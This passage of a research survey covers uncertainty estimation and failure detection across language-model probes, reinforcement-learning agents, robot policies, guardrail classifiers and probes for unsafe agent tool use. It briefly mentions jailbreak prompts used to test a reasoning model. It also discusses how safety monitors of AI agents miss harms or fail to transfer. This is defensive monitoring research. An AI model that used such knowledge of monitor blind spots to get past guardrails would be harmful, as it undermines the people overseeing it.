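Some probes do transfer to other datasets. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a probe trained on either of two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K or OlympiadBench, beat every baseline on the other. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) had mixed results. On a new dataset, probes on a Llama model kept 81% of their advantage over always guessing the more common label, while probes on Gemma and Qwen models lost all of it and did worse than that guess on average. Better-balanced labels may help. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting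 Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) reports that controlling for features of the answers improved transfer in five of six cases, but those probes also read a different token, which could explain some of the improvement.

A developer with a few hundred labeled examples from the intended task therefore has good reason to train a probe. Without those examples, sequence probability is the safer choice for short answers.

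A probe is even harder to move to a new model, because its weights are fitted to one network's activations. MICE and ACUTE both train a separate estimator for each model. Training the same model further can also make an estimator out of date. In the IPoET experiments, refitting the estimator after the model had changed improved its scores, especially on unfamiliar datasets.

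## Reinforcement-learning agents: uncertainty estimates in unfamiliar states

A language model may give one bad answer to an unfamiliar question, but an agent in an unfamiliar state keeps acting, and each action can take it further from its training data. Much of the research on agents therefore uses uncertainty estimates to detect unfamiliar states, a narrower task than predicting success, so that a person or a simpler controller can take over.

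### State, action, value and the world's response

Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three signals. A novelty detector compares the agent's recent observations with its training data and ignores its decisions. Policy uncertainty is the disagreement among several trained agents about which action to take. Value uncertainty is the disagreement among several value functions about the expected return. For agents with action distributions πᵢ and value functions Vᵢ, the two kinds of disagreement are

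$$U_\pi(s)=\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_i(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\bar\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big), \qquad U_V(s)=\sum_i \big|V_i(s)-\bar V(s)\big|$$

where bars denote averages and D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical. An agent that learns a model of its environment can also be uncertain about how the world will respond. In that case, several learned models predict different next states after the same action.

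A policy may work well in a state it has never seen, so intervening whenever a state is new can be needless. Rotman and colleagues compared the three signals on an agent that chooses the resolution of streamed video and can switch to a simple rule when it is uncertain. Because a more cautious threshold could make one signal look better than the others, they set the thresholds so that all three versions performed equally well on familiar networks. On unfamiliar networks, the choice of signal had a large effect on performance.

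### Why a confident action can come from an unfamiliar state

A policy network turns any input into action probabilities that sum to one, and it can give one action a high probability even in an unfamiliar state. For example, an agent trained in mazes whose exit is always on the right may learn to go right with a probability of 0.99, then do the same in a mirrored maze because nothing in training discouraged it. Equal probabilities are just as hard to interpret, because a perfectly informed agent can give two equally good routes a probability of 0.5 each. Many algorithms also reward entropy to encourage exploration, so how evenly the probabilities are spread depends partly on the size of that bonus.

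Bykovets, Metz and colleagues (2022), in *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization*, tested whether uncertainty estimates could distinguish unfamiliar states from familiar ones for PPO agents in four Atari games. The unfamiliar states came from recordings of advanced levels that the agents were not good enough to reach. The entropy of the action distribution (AUROC 0.45 to 0.53) and the probability of the top action (0.49 to 0.53) were both about as good as guessing.

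### Early tests: ensembles against dropout

*Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2019) compares two forms of Monte Carlo dropout with two bootstrap ensembles, which use the ten-headed design described in the first section. During training, the agent always started in the left half of a grid of 12 by 4 squares and had to reach a goal in the right half. At test time, the researchers swapped the two sides.

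Uncertainty about familiar states should fall as training proceeds, but it fell reliably only for the ensembles. Their uncertainty was also higher in the mirrored grid than in familiar states throughout training. With dropout, uncertainty was sometimes higher in the familiar states, so no single threshold would have separated the two at every stage. This may be because ordinary dropout adds the same amount of randomness however much data the network has seen. A version that learns its dropout rates did no better, although it should have avoided this problem.

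In a larger test the following year, Sedlmeier and colleagues moved the start and goal by varying amounts and added a simulated lunar lander whose landing pad shifted away from its training position. They flagged a state as unfamiliar when its uncertainty was more than one standard deviation above the training average. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unfamiliar states caught. In the grid, the ensembles scored from 0.67 for the smallest change to 0.96 for a large one, while dropout ranged from 0.02 to 0.74 with no clear relation to the size of the change. The ensembles' lowest score is unimpressive, because flagging every state would score 0.67 if half of them were unfamiliar. Both environments were also deterministic, so the test didn't show whether the methods can distinguish uncertainty caused by unfamiliar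 states from uncertainty caused by randomness in the environment.

### The trade-off with reward in PPO

Ensembles did much worse when Bykovets and colleagues added them to PPO. They tested agents on the Atari games and on four simulated robots, creating unfamiliar states for the robots by changing gravity, friction or body dimensions. Besides ensembles of four networks, they tested dropout, DropConnect (which switches off connections instead of units) and Masksembles (which uses a small fixed set of masks to divide one network into overlapping parts). The table shows averages over the four tasks in each group, calculated from their results. Reward is given as a percentage of the reward with ordinary PPO.

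| Method | Reward, robots | Reward, Atari | AUROC of value uncertainty, robots | AUROC of value uncertainty, Atari | AUROC of policy uncertainty, robots | AUROC of policy uncertainty, Atari |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masksembles | 86% | 87% | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Dropout | 45% | 89% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| DropConnect | 27% | 86% | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Ensemble of four | 15% | 22% | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.46 |

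PPO is designed to learn from actions that the current policy has just taken. The four ensemble members shared one pool of experience, so each learned largely from the others' actions. Bykovets and colleagues suggest that this kept the members from learning well. More similar members would learn better, but they would also disagree less in unfamiliar states. Masksembles lets the designer balance learning against disagreement by setting how much the masks overlap.

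The detection scores are not fully comparable, because each agent's behavior determines which states count as familiar. The ensemble reached an AUROC of 0.97 on a walking robot only because its policy had collapsed and visited almost identical states. Value uncertainty can also be high in familiar states. On a four-legged robot, it rose at the start of every episode, when the robot was still in the air and no action made much difference.

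### A car that gives way when its ensemble disagrees

Ensembles have worked better with Q-learning, which can learn from old experience. In *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections* (Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg, 2020), a simulated car decides whether to cross an intersection, give way or follow another car. Ten ensemble members estimate the value of each action, each by adding the outputs of a trained network and a fixed, random one. Training cancels out the random part where data are plentiful, but in rare situations the random differences remain, so the ten estimates diverge.

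The uncertainty of an action is the standard deviation of the ten values divided by their mean:

$$c_v(s,a)=\frac{\mathrm{std}_k\,Q_k(s,a)}{\mathrm{mean}_k\,Q_k(s,a)}$$

This ratio averaged about 0.04 for the actions the trained agent chose in ordinary traffic, and 99% of the values were below 0.15. Hoel and colleagues therefore ruled out any action with a ratio above 0.2. If no action qualified, the car gave way and could brake harder than usual.

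Without this rule, the trained agent still had occasional collisions in 100 test episodes with familiar traffic, and the rule eliminated them. In one case, uncertainty had risen early enough before the crash for the agent to brake. During training, other cars had driven at 8 to 12 meters per second. When the researchers raised their speed to as much as 20 meters per second, the rule prevented most collisions and triggered the fallback more often.

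Zero collisions in 100 episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Hoel and colleagues also chose the threshold after looking at test episodes from the same distribution. Their experiment doesn't show whether the car avoided collisions because it detected unfamiliar states well or because it braked more often. Testing this would require a comparison with a car that brakes equally often at random times. A mean near zero also makes the ratio large even when the ten networks nearly agree.

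### Disagreement as a penalty in offline learning

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed record of past behavior, without letting it try anything new. A standard update for action values is

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

If the data contain no example of action a′ in state s′, the agent's estimate of that action's value is a guess, and taking the maximum over actions tends to select guesses that are too high. An agent that could try the action would discover the mistake, but an offline agent can't, so the error spreads to other states through further updates.

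One remedy is to subtract the disagreement σ(s) among several value functions from their average:

$$V_{\text{pess}}(s)=\bar V(s)-\kappa\,\sigma(s)$$

The weight κ sets how pessimistic the agent is about poorly covered states. Some methods apply the same idea to uncertainty about how the environment will respond to an action. They lower the reward where learned models of the environment make different predictions.

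The size of σ is meaningful only relative to the scale of returns. A disagreement of 0.5 is large if returns run from 0 to 1 but trivial if they run into the thousands, so a fixed cutoff can't carry over between tasks. The subtraction still works if the units of reward change, because both terms scale together. But the best κ can still differ between tasks, because the relation between disagreement and actual error also depends on the data and the networks.

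Upadhyay (2026), in *UNIQ*, puts disagreement on a common scale with split conformal calibration, a method for turning errors on held-out data into a threshold with a known error rate. It has three steps:

1. Set aside n calibration examples that the model does not train on.
2. Compute a score αᵢ for how badly the model fits each one.
3. Choose an error rate δ and let q̂ be the ⌈(1 − δ)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest score, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

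A new example then scores at most q̂ with probability at least 1 − δ. With 99 calibration examples and δ = 0.1, q̂ is the 90th smallest score. If the new example comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, and at least 90 of those ranks put it no higher than q̂. The argument requires only exchangeability, meaning every ordering of the examples is equally probable. The guarantee holds on average over examples, so the model could still fail every time in some rare kind of state.

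In UNIQ, the score for a recorded step measures how far the value of a state is from the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Dividing disagreement by the resulting threshold gives a number without units:

$$\alpha_i=\big|r_i+\gamma\bar V(s_i')-\bar V(s_i)\big|,\qquad u(s)=\frac{\sigma(s)}{\hat q}$$

Multiplying all rewards by 100 also multiplies σ and q̂ by 100 and leaves u unchanged. Where u is high, UNIQ trains the value function toward more modest outcomes in the data instead of the best ones.

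The conformal guarantee applies to α, not to the disagreement σ, so Upadhyay calls the division a global rescaling, not a guarantee for each state. The division also leaves the ranking of states within a task unchanged. Once the agent acts, its choices determine which states it visits, so those states are no longer exchangeable with the recorded ones.

On nine simulated locomotion tasks, UNIQ's average normalized score was 85.2, compared with 81.6 for IQL, the method it extends. EDAC, which trains a large ensemble of critics, reached 92.9 but needs an estimated ten times as much memory. Without the rescaling, UNIQ's score on one hopping task dropped from 59.3 to 16.1. The size of that drop is uncertain because the comparison used a single run and the score on the same task was 101.6 in the main results. UNIQ still subtracts κσ, where σ is the raw disagreement, and Upadhyay had to choose κ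 separately for different tasks. On the hopping task, raising κ from 0 to 1 cut the score from 58.1 to 13.7.

### Learned failure detectors for robots

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on such a model's last-layer activations to predict whether the attempt will fail. Each training attempt needs only one label, success or failure. *SAFE* compares this learned score with token probability and with disagreement among ten sampled actions on the same attempts. The table shows the AUROC on tasks that the small network was not trained on.

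| Score | OpenVLA | π0-FAST | π0 | π0, second simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least probable action token | 0.54 | 0.69 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Variance of ten sampled actions | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Entropy over clusters of ten actions | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Distance to past successes and failures | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| SAFE, simple network | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
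| SAFE, recurrent network | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

Token probability is missing for π0 because that model generates continuous movements, not tokens. SAFE was clearly ahead in the second simulator and slightly ahead with OpenVLA, but not in the other two settings. On familiar tasks, the distance measure and SAFE both averaged between 0.81 and 0.82. On unseen tasks, the distance measure fell to 0.74 and the two versions of SAFE fell to 0.77 and 0.78, so training mainly improved transfer to unseen tasks. SAFE's lead in the second simulator was its largest but also the least certain, because that simulator had only one unseen task per robot.

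SAFE transferred better than many of the language-model probes in the previous section, perhaps because robot failures look alike across tasks. A missed grasp or a frozen arm can cause almost any task to fail. SAFE also adds less than a millisecond per step, while sampling ten actions made π0 about 1.5 times slower. SAFE's alarm threshold comes from conformal calibration on successful attempts at familiar tasks, so the guaranteed limit on false alarms doesn't extend to new tasks, where attempts aren't exchangeable with the calibration data.

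A learned detector doesn't need access to activations. *ActProbe* (2026) uses only the size of the robot's planned movements and how much each plan differs from the one before. It reports a 9% lead in AUROC over SAFE, its strongest competitor, for early detection on unseen tasks.

These detectors are limited by how few failures they have to learn from. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.99 in one test, but 0.84 and 0.70 on two physical-robot tasks with at most 11 and 14 recorded failures. An operator had stopped the failing attempts early, so only about two seconds of each failure were recorded. In a task with cups, the detector missed all four failures on the first cup but caught all six on the second. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) adds that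 collecting failures can be dangerous, and that the collected failures may not include the kinds that occur in use. Its alternative method measures how much a model's actions change when the model's weights are changed slightly.

### Where ensembles earn their cost

Ensembles can detect failures without any examples of failure. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) studied policies that turn random noise into a sequence of actions by moving it step by step along a learned velocity field. They measured how much the velocities predicted by two separately fine-tuned policies differed, and set the threshold for raising an alarm using only successful attempts.

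The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone. The ensemble reached 72%, and the best alternative, a novelty detector, reached 64%. Most of the difference came from unfamiliar scenes that the robot could handle. The ensemble left 81% of successful attempts alone, compared with 58% and 54% for two novelty detectors. On the physical robot, accuracy rose with the computation spent:

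| Estimate | Balanced accuracy | Time per decision, relative to the policy alone |
|---|---|---|
| One policy with randomly perturbed weights | 68% | 1.17 |
| Two policies, cheapest version | 70% | 1.19 |
| Two policies, full version | 73% | 1.53 |
| Four policies | 78% | 2.48 |

These times exclude the training of the additional policies. Römer and colleagues did not include a detector trained on failures, and *SAFE* did not include an ensemble, so it is unknown whether such a detector or an ensemble is better on the same attempts.

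If the goal is to find out which tasks need more training data, a single policy may be enough. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, measure how far a policy's activations z are from those on its training demonstrations Z:

$$u(z)=1-k(z,Z)\,(K_{ZZ}+\lambda I)^{-1}\,k(Z,z)$$

Here k is a similarity that falls from 1 toward 0 with distance, K_ZZ contains the similarities among the demonstrations, and λ is a small constant. The score rises from near 0 at a demonstration to near 1 far from all of them. Keller and colleagues compared it with Römer and colleagues' ensemble on ten simulated household tasks. The second column below is the rank correlation between a task's average uncertainty and its failure rate, and the third is the AUROC for predicting failures within a task.

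| Score | Correlation across tasks | AUROC within a task | GPU-minutes to score 500 starting situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-policy ensemble | 0.75 | 0.55 | 38.8 |
| Distance score, vision-language layers | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.8 |
| Distance score, action layers | 0.75 | 0.61 | 8.9 |
| Number of demonstrations of the task | 0.82 | 0.50 | None |

The number of demonstrations for each task predicted task failure at least as well as any of the uncertainty scores. The count is useless for a new task or a changed scene, but its success shows that the correlation between the scores and failure across tasks mostly reflects how much training data each task had. No score predicted failure well within a task, partly because outcomes varied by chance. In the later of the two stages tested, 44% of the variation in outcomes was between repeated attempts from the same starting position.

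### Errors that every member shares

An ensemble cannot reveal a mistake that all its members make. If members predict Vₖ, their average is V̄ and the true value is V*, then

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (V_k-V^*)^2=\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (V_k-\bar V)^2+(\bar V-V^*)^2$$

Disagreement measures only the first term on the right. If five value functions all predict a success probability close to 0.9 and the true probability is 0.2, the disagreement is almost zero but the error is about 0.7.

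Ensemble members are likely to share errors when they have much in common. Sedlmeier and colleagues' ten heads use the same lower layers, and Römer and colleagues fine-tune the same pretrained model several times on the same data in a different order. If the demonstrations contain a systematic mistake, every member will learn it. Adding members makes the disagreement estimate less noisy but doesn't reduce the errors they share.

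Checking whether a robot's plans stay consistent over time can miss the same kind of failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) distinguishes erratic failures, in which a robot's plans keep changing, from failures in which it steadily carries out actions that don't solve the task. Its monitor checks consistency for the first kind and uses a separate vision-language model to assess progress for the second. Consistency checks can also raise false alarms. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) found that plans change sharply when a robot commits to one of several valid ways of doing a task.

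A detector trained on outcomes can catch an error that every network in an ensemble makes, because its labels come from what actually happened, but only if its training data includes similar failures. An ensemble is therefore most useful where failures are too rare or dangerous to collect, running the networks takes little compute, and a safe fallback exists, as in the intersection task studied by Hoel and colleagues.

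## Contrastive safety scores: what they measure

Contrastive safety scores come from comparing safe and unsafe examples or descriptions. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) and *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) train a model's internal representations to separate safe cases from unsafe ones. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) ranks internal features by how differently they respond to preferred and rejected answers. *Seeing Before Colliding* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) compares camera images with captions that describe safe and dangerous driving.

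Only some of these methods produce a probability. Pham and colleagues' classifier and Luo and colleagues' "safety head" both output numbers between 0 and 1 that their designers treat as probabilities. Shi and colleagues' score describes a feature rather than an answer, and the caption comparison gives the difference between two similarities. Neither calculation relates its result to how often harm occurs.

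### One safety case in several formats

A guardrail is a classifier that labels a language model's inputs and outputs as safe or unsafe. Guardrails trained on chat messages often miss the same harm in another format, such as a record of an agent's tool calls. Pham and colleagues took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and had a language model rewrite each one as a longer conversation, as a record of one agent's actions, and as a record of several agents working together. They trained UniGuard, a guardrail with 600 million parameters, on the original messages and these rewritten versions.

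The training combines an ordinary classification loss with two others. The contrastive loss uses a vector zᵢ of length 1 to represent version i of a case:

$$L_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a\in A(i)}e^{z_i\cdot z_a/\tau}}$$

P(i) contains the other versions of the same case with the same label, A(i) adds the other cases in the batch, and τ sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The loss falls when versions of one case have similar vectors and different cases have dissimilar ones. Two unsafe cases about different harms therefore count as a mismatch. The contrastive loss mainly trains the model to ignore the format, while the classification loss trains it to separate safe cases from unsafe ones.

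The calibration loss compares c, the model's confidence in its label for one version, with r, the average probability that it gives the correct label in the other versions:

$$\lambda_{\text{over}}\max(0,\,c-r-\delta_+)^2+\lambda_{\text{under}}\max(0,\,r-c-\delta_-)^2$$

The tolerances δ₊ and δ₋ allow small gaps. The loss weights overconfidence more heavily because an overconfident guardrail may let harm through without review. If the model is 95% confident in one version but gives the correct label an average probability of 0.70 in the others, the loss pushes its confidence toward 0.70. The target r measures consistency across formats, not how often the model is right.

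Pham and colleagues tested UniGuard on three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats. ATBench contains records of agents' actions, while PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench test whether behavior breaks a written policy. The table gives the F1 score for detecting unsafe cases, followed by the ECE.

| Version | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original guardrail | 0.10, 0.49 | 0.04, 0.41 | 0.57, 0.40 |
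| UniGuard | 0.66, 0.08 | 0.65, 0.10 | 0.75, 0.06 |
| Without the contrastive loss | 0.43, 0.11 | 0.38, 0.09 | 0.64, 0.06 |
| Without the calibration loss | 0.66, 0.26 | 0.67, 0.38 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| Without either | 0.47, 0.39 | 0.55, 0.38 | 0.66, 0.22 |
| Temperature scaling as the calibration step | 0.66, 0.22 | 0.65, 0.21 | 0.75, 0.12 |

Contrastive training mainly helped detection. Removing it cut the average F1 from 0.69 to 0.48 but left the average ECE at 0.08. Removing the calibration loss left F1 at 0.69 and raised the ECE to 0.30. The calibration loss seems to depend on the contrastive loss, because the average F1 was lower with the calibration loss alone (0.48) than with neither loss (0.56).

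Temperature scaling reduced the ECE less, probably because the researchers fitted it to the training formats. Thermometer, which learns to predict a suitable temperature, came close to UniGuard with an average ECE of 0.10. Small differences in this table mean little. Temperature scaling can't change which of two labels is more probable, so it should leave F1 unchanged, yet F1 on PolicyGuardBench is two points lower with it than without calibration. The two rows may come from separate training runs.

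If uncertain cases go to a human reviewer, UniGuard handles 73 to 78% of cases itself, compared with 34 to 42% without the calibration loss. The uncalibrated version had a higher F1 on the cases it kept, so this comparison doesn't show which version would make fewer errors with the same number of reviews. Pham and colleagues caution that their training data are synthetic and that they tested new formats but not new kinds of harm.

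### Safe and unsafe reasoning

A reasoning model may write harmful reasoning and then refuse to answer. Luo and colleagues address this with CRAFT, a method that uses the activations at the last token of the reasoning. Contrastive training moves safe and unsafe reasoning toward separate centers, with a "rethink" category between them for doubtful cases. A safety head then learns to output 1 for safe reasoning, 0.5 for doubtful reasoning and 0 for unsafe reasoning, and also to match a classifier that reads the text. The 0.5 is a convention and doesn't mean that half of the doubtful cases were harmful.

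Reinforcement learning then uses the safety head's output p_z as part of the reward. One term is 1 − |p_z − p_y|, where p_y is an outside classifier's probability that the final answer is safe. This term is highest when the two scores agree, even if both are 0. Separate terms reward safety itself. Luo and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Thinking with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. Averaged over reasoning and answers, the harm score fell from 0.52 to 0.10. It was 0.37 without the agreement term and 0.42 without the contrastive training.

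These results show that the contrast is useful for training, but they don't show that p_z is calibrated. A model could increase the agreement reward by reasoning more safely, or by shifting its hidden state while writing the same text. The paper's proof that training removes disagreement between p_z and p_y assumes that small shifts like this are possible. However, GPT-4o judged the written reasoning to be much safer after training, so training changed more than the hidden state. The main experiments don't measure whether a p_z of 0.9 means the same thing after training as before.

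### Ranking features inside a reward model

Shi and colleagues use contrast to find out what a reward model responds to. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large set, here 64 out of 16,384. For each feature i, they add up its activation over preferred answers (hᵢ⁺) and over rejected answers (hᵢ⁻) in a set of safety-related comparisons. What they call the contrastive safety score is

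$$s_i=\frac{h_i^+-h_i^-}{h_i^++h_i^-+C}$$

where C is the average of hᵢ⁺ + hᵢ⁻ over all features. It keeps rare features from getting extreme scores. If C is 20, a feature with totals of 30 and 10 scores 0.33, while one with totals of 3 and 1 scores only 0.08, although both are three times as active in preferred answers.

A score of 0.33 does not mean a 33% probability, and even a score's sign is hard to interpret. The top-ranked feature has a score of 0.59, which by the formula means it is more active in preferred answers, yet GPT-4o described it as capturing content that promotes harmful or discriminatory material. The feature may also respond to refusals that name the harm.

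The score is still good at finding features that matter. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the top-ranked features for relevance to safety, kept 32, and used them to rank the comparisons in the training data. Reversing the labels of a small number of top-ranked comparisons made a newly trained reward model much worse at judging safety but hardly affected its judgment of ordinary chat. Removing the lowest-ranked comparisons improved its safety judgments.

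### A probe for harmful agent behavior

The approach used in the correctness probes discussed earlier also works for unsafe conduct. In *Agent Safety from Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) apply it to a complete record of an agent's messages and tool calls. They distinguish harmful content, which is visible in a single message, from unsafe tool use, which depends on the context. For example, a payment to the right vendor for the right amount is unsafe if the user only authorized a review of the invoice.

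To isolate unsafe tool use, the researchers compared pairs of records with identical messages and an identical final action. In the unsafe record of each pair, the description of the tool that the agent called lacked some information. The outputs of three guardrails ranked these pairs no better than chance. However, the average difference between the guardrails' activations on unsafe and safe records gave a direction that ranked up to 94% of pairs correctly, and up to 98% in general-purpose models. When the researchers made the same edit to the description of a tool that the agent never called, the ranking fell to near chance, so the direction responds to more than missing text.

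The direction for harmful content was nearly perpendicular to the one for unsafe tool use, and each worked less well on the other kind of harm. A detector trained only on harmful messages may therefore miss dangerous actions.

Jiao and Anderson then trained a logistic probe, part of a method they call TACIT, on records from six benchmarks. They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes.

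| Detector | Tested on new records from the same benchmarks | Tested on a benchmark left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG, the best guardrail tested | 62.3 | 61.1 |
| Probe on Qwen3-4B | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| Several layers of Qwen3-4B combined | 86.2 | 65.7 |
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 81.6 | 58.3 |
| Several layers of Llama 3.1 8B combined | 85.4 | 63.5 |

Much of the lead disappeared on benchmarks missing from the training data, as it did for correctness probes. On TraceSafe, the source of the tool-use pairs, the Qwen probe scored 77.5 when its training data included that benchmark and 41.7 when it was left out. Each benchmark defines "unsafe" in its own way, so some of the drop may reflect different labeling rules.

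Macro-F1 also does not measure calibration. The probe's training gave safe and unsafe records equal total weight within each benchmark, but unsafe records are presumably much rarer in ordinary use. Suppose the probe is perfectly calibrated on evenly balanced data and 1% of real records are unsafe. On the balanced data, a score of 0.9 means the odds that a record is unsafe are 9 to 1. In use, those odds become 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. A developer would have to recalibrate the probe before treating its output as the probability that a record is unsafe.

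### What else differs between safe and unsafe examples

A contrast can pick up anything that differs between its two sides. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, Barrios and Barrios (2026) looked for unintended differences in six benchmarks for judging whether a scene makes a request dangerous. In the chat part of one of them, MSSBench, unsafe images tend to be larger. A rule that labels an image unsafe if its longest side exceeds 640 pixels got 82.3% of the labels right. Only one of the seven commercial models they tested, Claude Opus 5.5, did better, with 88.4%. On another benchmark, HoliSafe, one model reached an AUROC of 0.91 from the written request alone. A developer who trained or tested a safety score on such data could mistake its reliance on these cues for an understanding of danger.

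A score can rank scenes correctly by danger and still be too low to flag the dangerous one. Barrios and Barrios compared the probabilities that a model gives to the answers "unsafe" and "safe". In one pair of scenes, the user asks for camera settings to photograph moving trains, first from above a rail yard and then while standing on the track. Qwen3.5-2B gave "unsafe" a probability of 8.5% in the first scene and 26.9% in the second, so with a threshold of 50% it labels both scenes safe. When the researchers asked the question without mentioning safety, the model gave camera settings in both cases and never mentioned the track.

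Most of the 14 open models they tested ranked such pairs more accurately than they labeled the scenes. For the two models that ranked MSSBench chat scenes best, moving the threshold would close only a third to a half of the gap between ranking and labeling accuracy. Most of the rest remains because the scores of safe and unsafe scenes overlap, so no single threshold can separate them.

### Turning captions into a driving signal

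CLIP is a model that learned from images and their captions to give matching pairs similar vectors. In June 2026, Tetteh and Fleming proposed using it, without further training, to warn a driving agent about collisions. Simulators usually record a safety violation only once a collision has begun, but a camera may show the danger earlier.

For FormulaOne, a simulated racing task, they wrote four captions about good driving, such as "the racecar is centered on the track and driving safely", and four about danger, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". Let s₊ and s₋ be an image's average similarity to the safe and dangerous captions. The margin m and the confidence κ are

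$$m=s_+-s_-,\qquad \kappa=|2\sigma(100m)-1|$$

An image with a margin of +0.01 is slightly closer to the safe captions, and one with a margin of −0.01 is slightly closer to the dangerous ones. Since σ(1) is 0.73 and σ(−1) is 0.27, both have a confidence of 0.46, so the confidence alone can't be used to tell which captions an image is closer to. This rarely matters for FormulaOne images from the driver's position, where the margin is positive 99% of the time, but images from other cameras have a positive margin less often.

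The June paper called κ "Bayes-optimal" and derived it from a model in which σ gives the probability of danger. Even if that model were right, κ would not be the probability that the safe-or-dangerous label is correct, because a 0.73 probability of danger gives a κ of 0.46. The factor of 100 is a default that nobody fitted to collision data. A "calibrated" version adjusts the formula to the typical spread of margins under a random driver, but it doesn't use collision data either.

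CLIP affected training in two ways. The reward included a small bonus equal to κ times the similarity to the safe captions. The average similarity to the dangerous captions helped set the penalty on cost in PPO-Lagrangian, a version of PPO that raises this penalty when the average cost exceeds a budget.

As evidence of early warning, Tetteh and Fleming showed one drive in which the danger score rose several steps before the cost did. They also reported that κ predicted simulator cost with AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.78 on two versions of the track. In MetaDrive, a simulator with other traffic, the share of catastrophic drives, defined as those costing more than four times the budget, fell from 41% to 26% in the medium setting. They reported no benefit in the easy and hard settings.

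### The September retest

Three months later, the same researchers withdrew most of these claims. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, used more test drives per trained agent and, in the hard setting, twice as many agents. The benefit disappeared in the medium setting and appeared in the hard one:

| MetaDrive setting | Catastrophes in June, without and with CLIP | Catastrophes in September, without and with CLIP |
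|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30%, 35% | 14%, 33% |
| Medium | 41%, 26% | 26%, 28% |
| Hard | 33%, 31% | 32%, 19% |

Chance differences between training runs could explain much of this. When Tetteh and Fleming trained a second set of agents with the same settings, the catastrophe rate changed by 7 to 8 points in each setting. Neither paper tested new traffic scenarios, because the simulator divided each test scenario's number by 10,000 and used the remainder, so scenario 10,007 was training scenario 7.

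The September paper also found that the scores gave no early warning of collisions. The AUROC figures of 0.82 and 0.78 measured how well the score detected that the car was already touching something, on the same images the researchers had used to fit it. For contacts within the next 1 to 40 steps, all 96 AUROC values for κ, the margin and the two caption scores were below 0.5. The score for the dangerous captions was therefore lower before a collision.

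The CLIP term had a negligible effect on the cost penalty. The average cost typically differed from the budget by about 15, while the CLIP term never exceeded 0.005. When the researchers replayed the training records without that term, the penalty weight changed by less than 0.0004. Averaging over a whole round of training also removes the order of events, so even a perfect collision warning would have lost its timing information.

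Nearly all of the return that the June paper reported for its method on the racetrack came from the CLIP bonus. The paper reported a return of about 32 at a cost within the budget, while other methods that stayed within the budget earned almost nothing. Without the bonus, the agents averaged 0.06. None of the tested agents completed even one of the track's seven stages, and those with lower costs had mostly driven less.

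### An audit with passive observation

If a score influences an agent's driving, it is hard to tell from the agent's collisions what the score measures. In *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (October 2026), Tetteh and Fleming therefore calculated κ for agents that never received it. They examined 130 contacts in 180 FormulaOne drives by three trained agents, counting only contacts that came after at least 20 contact-free steps. They compared the moments before each contact with contact-free moments from the same drive.

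The confidence κ dropped by about 0.16 roughly twenty steps before contact and stayed at that level until contact. The drop was still between 0.13 and 0.15 when the researchers compared only moments with similar distances and directions to the nearest obstacle. So κ carries some information about coming contacts that distance to the obstacle doesn't explain.

The score might respond to the obstacle, or to a view that no longer looks like the view from a car on a racetrack. A car that has turned off its line has an unusual view well before it hits anything. Tetteh and Fleming ran several tests to separate these explanations. The effects below are in standard deviations within a drive, and a negative number means the score dropped before contact.

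| Test | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, nearest obstacle close | −0.34 | −1.07 to +0.33 |
| Confidence, nearest obstacle far away | −1.37 | −1.79 to −0.96 |
| Similarity to the safe captions | −0.53 | −0.87 to −0.19 |
| Similarity to negated safe captions | −0.51 | −0.84 to −0.17 |
| Similarity to absurd captions about the racecar | −0.36 | −0.73 to 0.00 |
| Similarity to captions about unrelated scenes | +0.44 | +0.03 to +0.86 |

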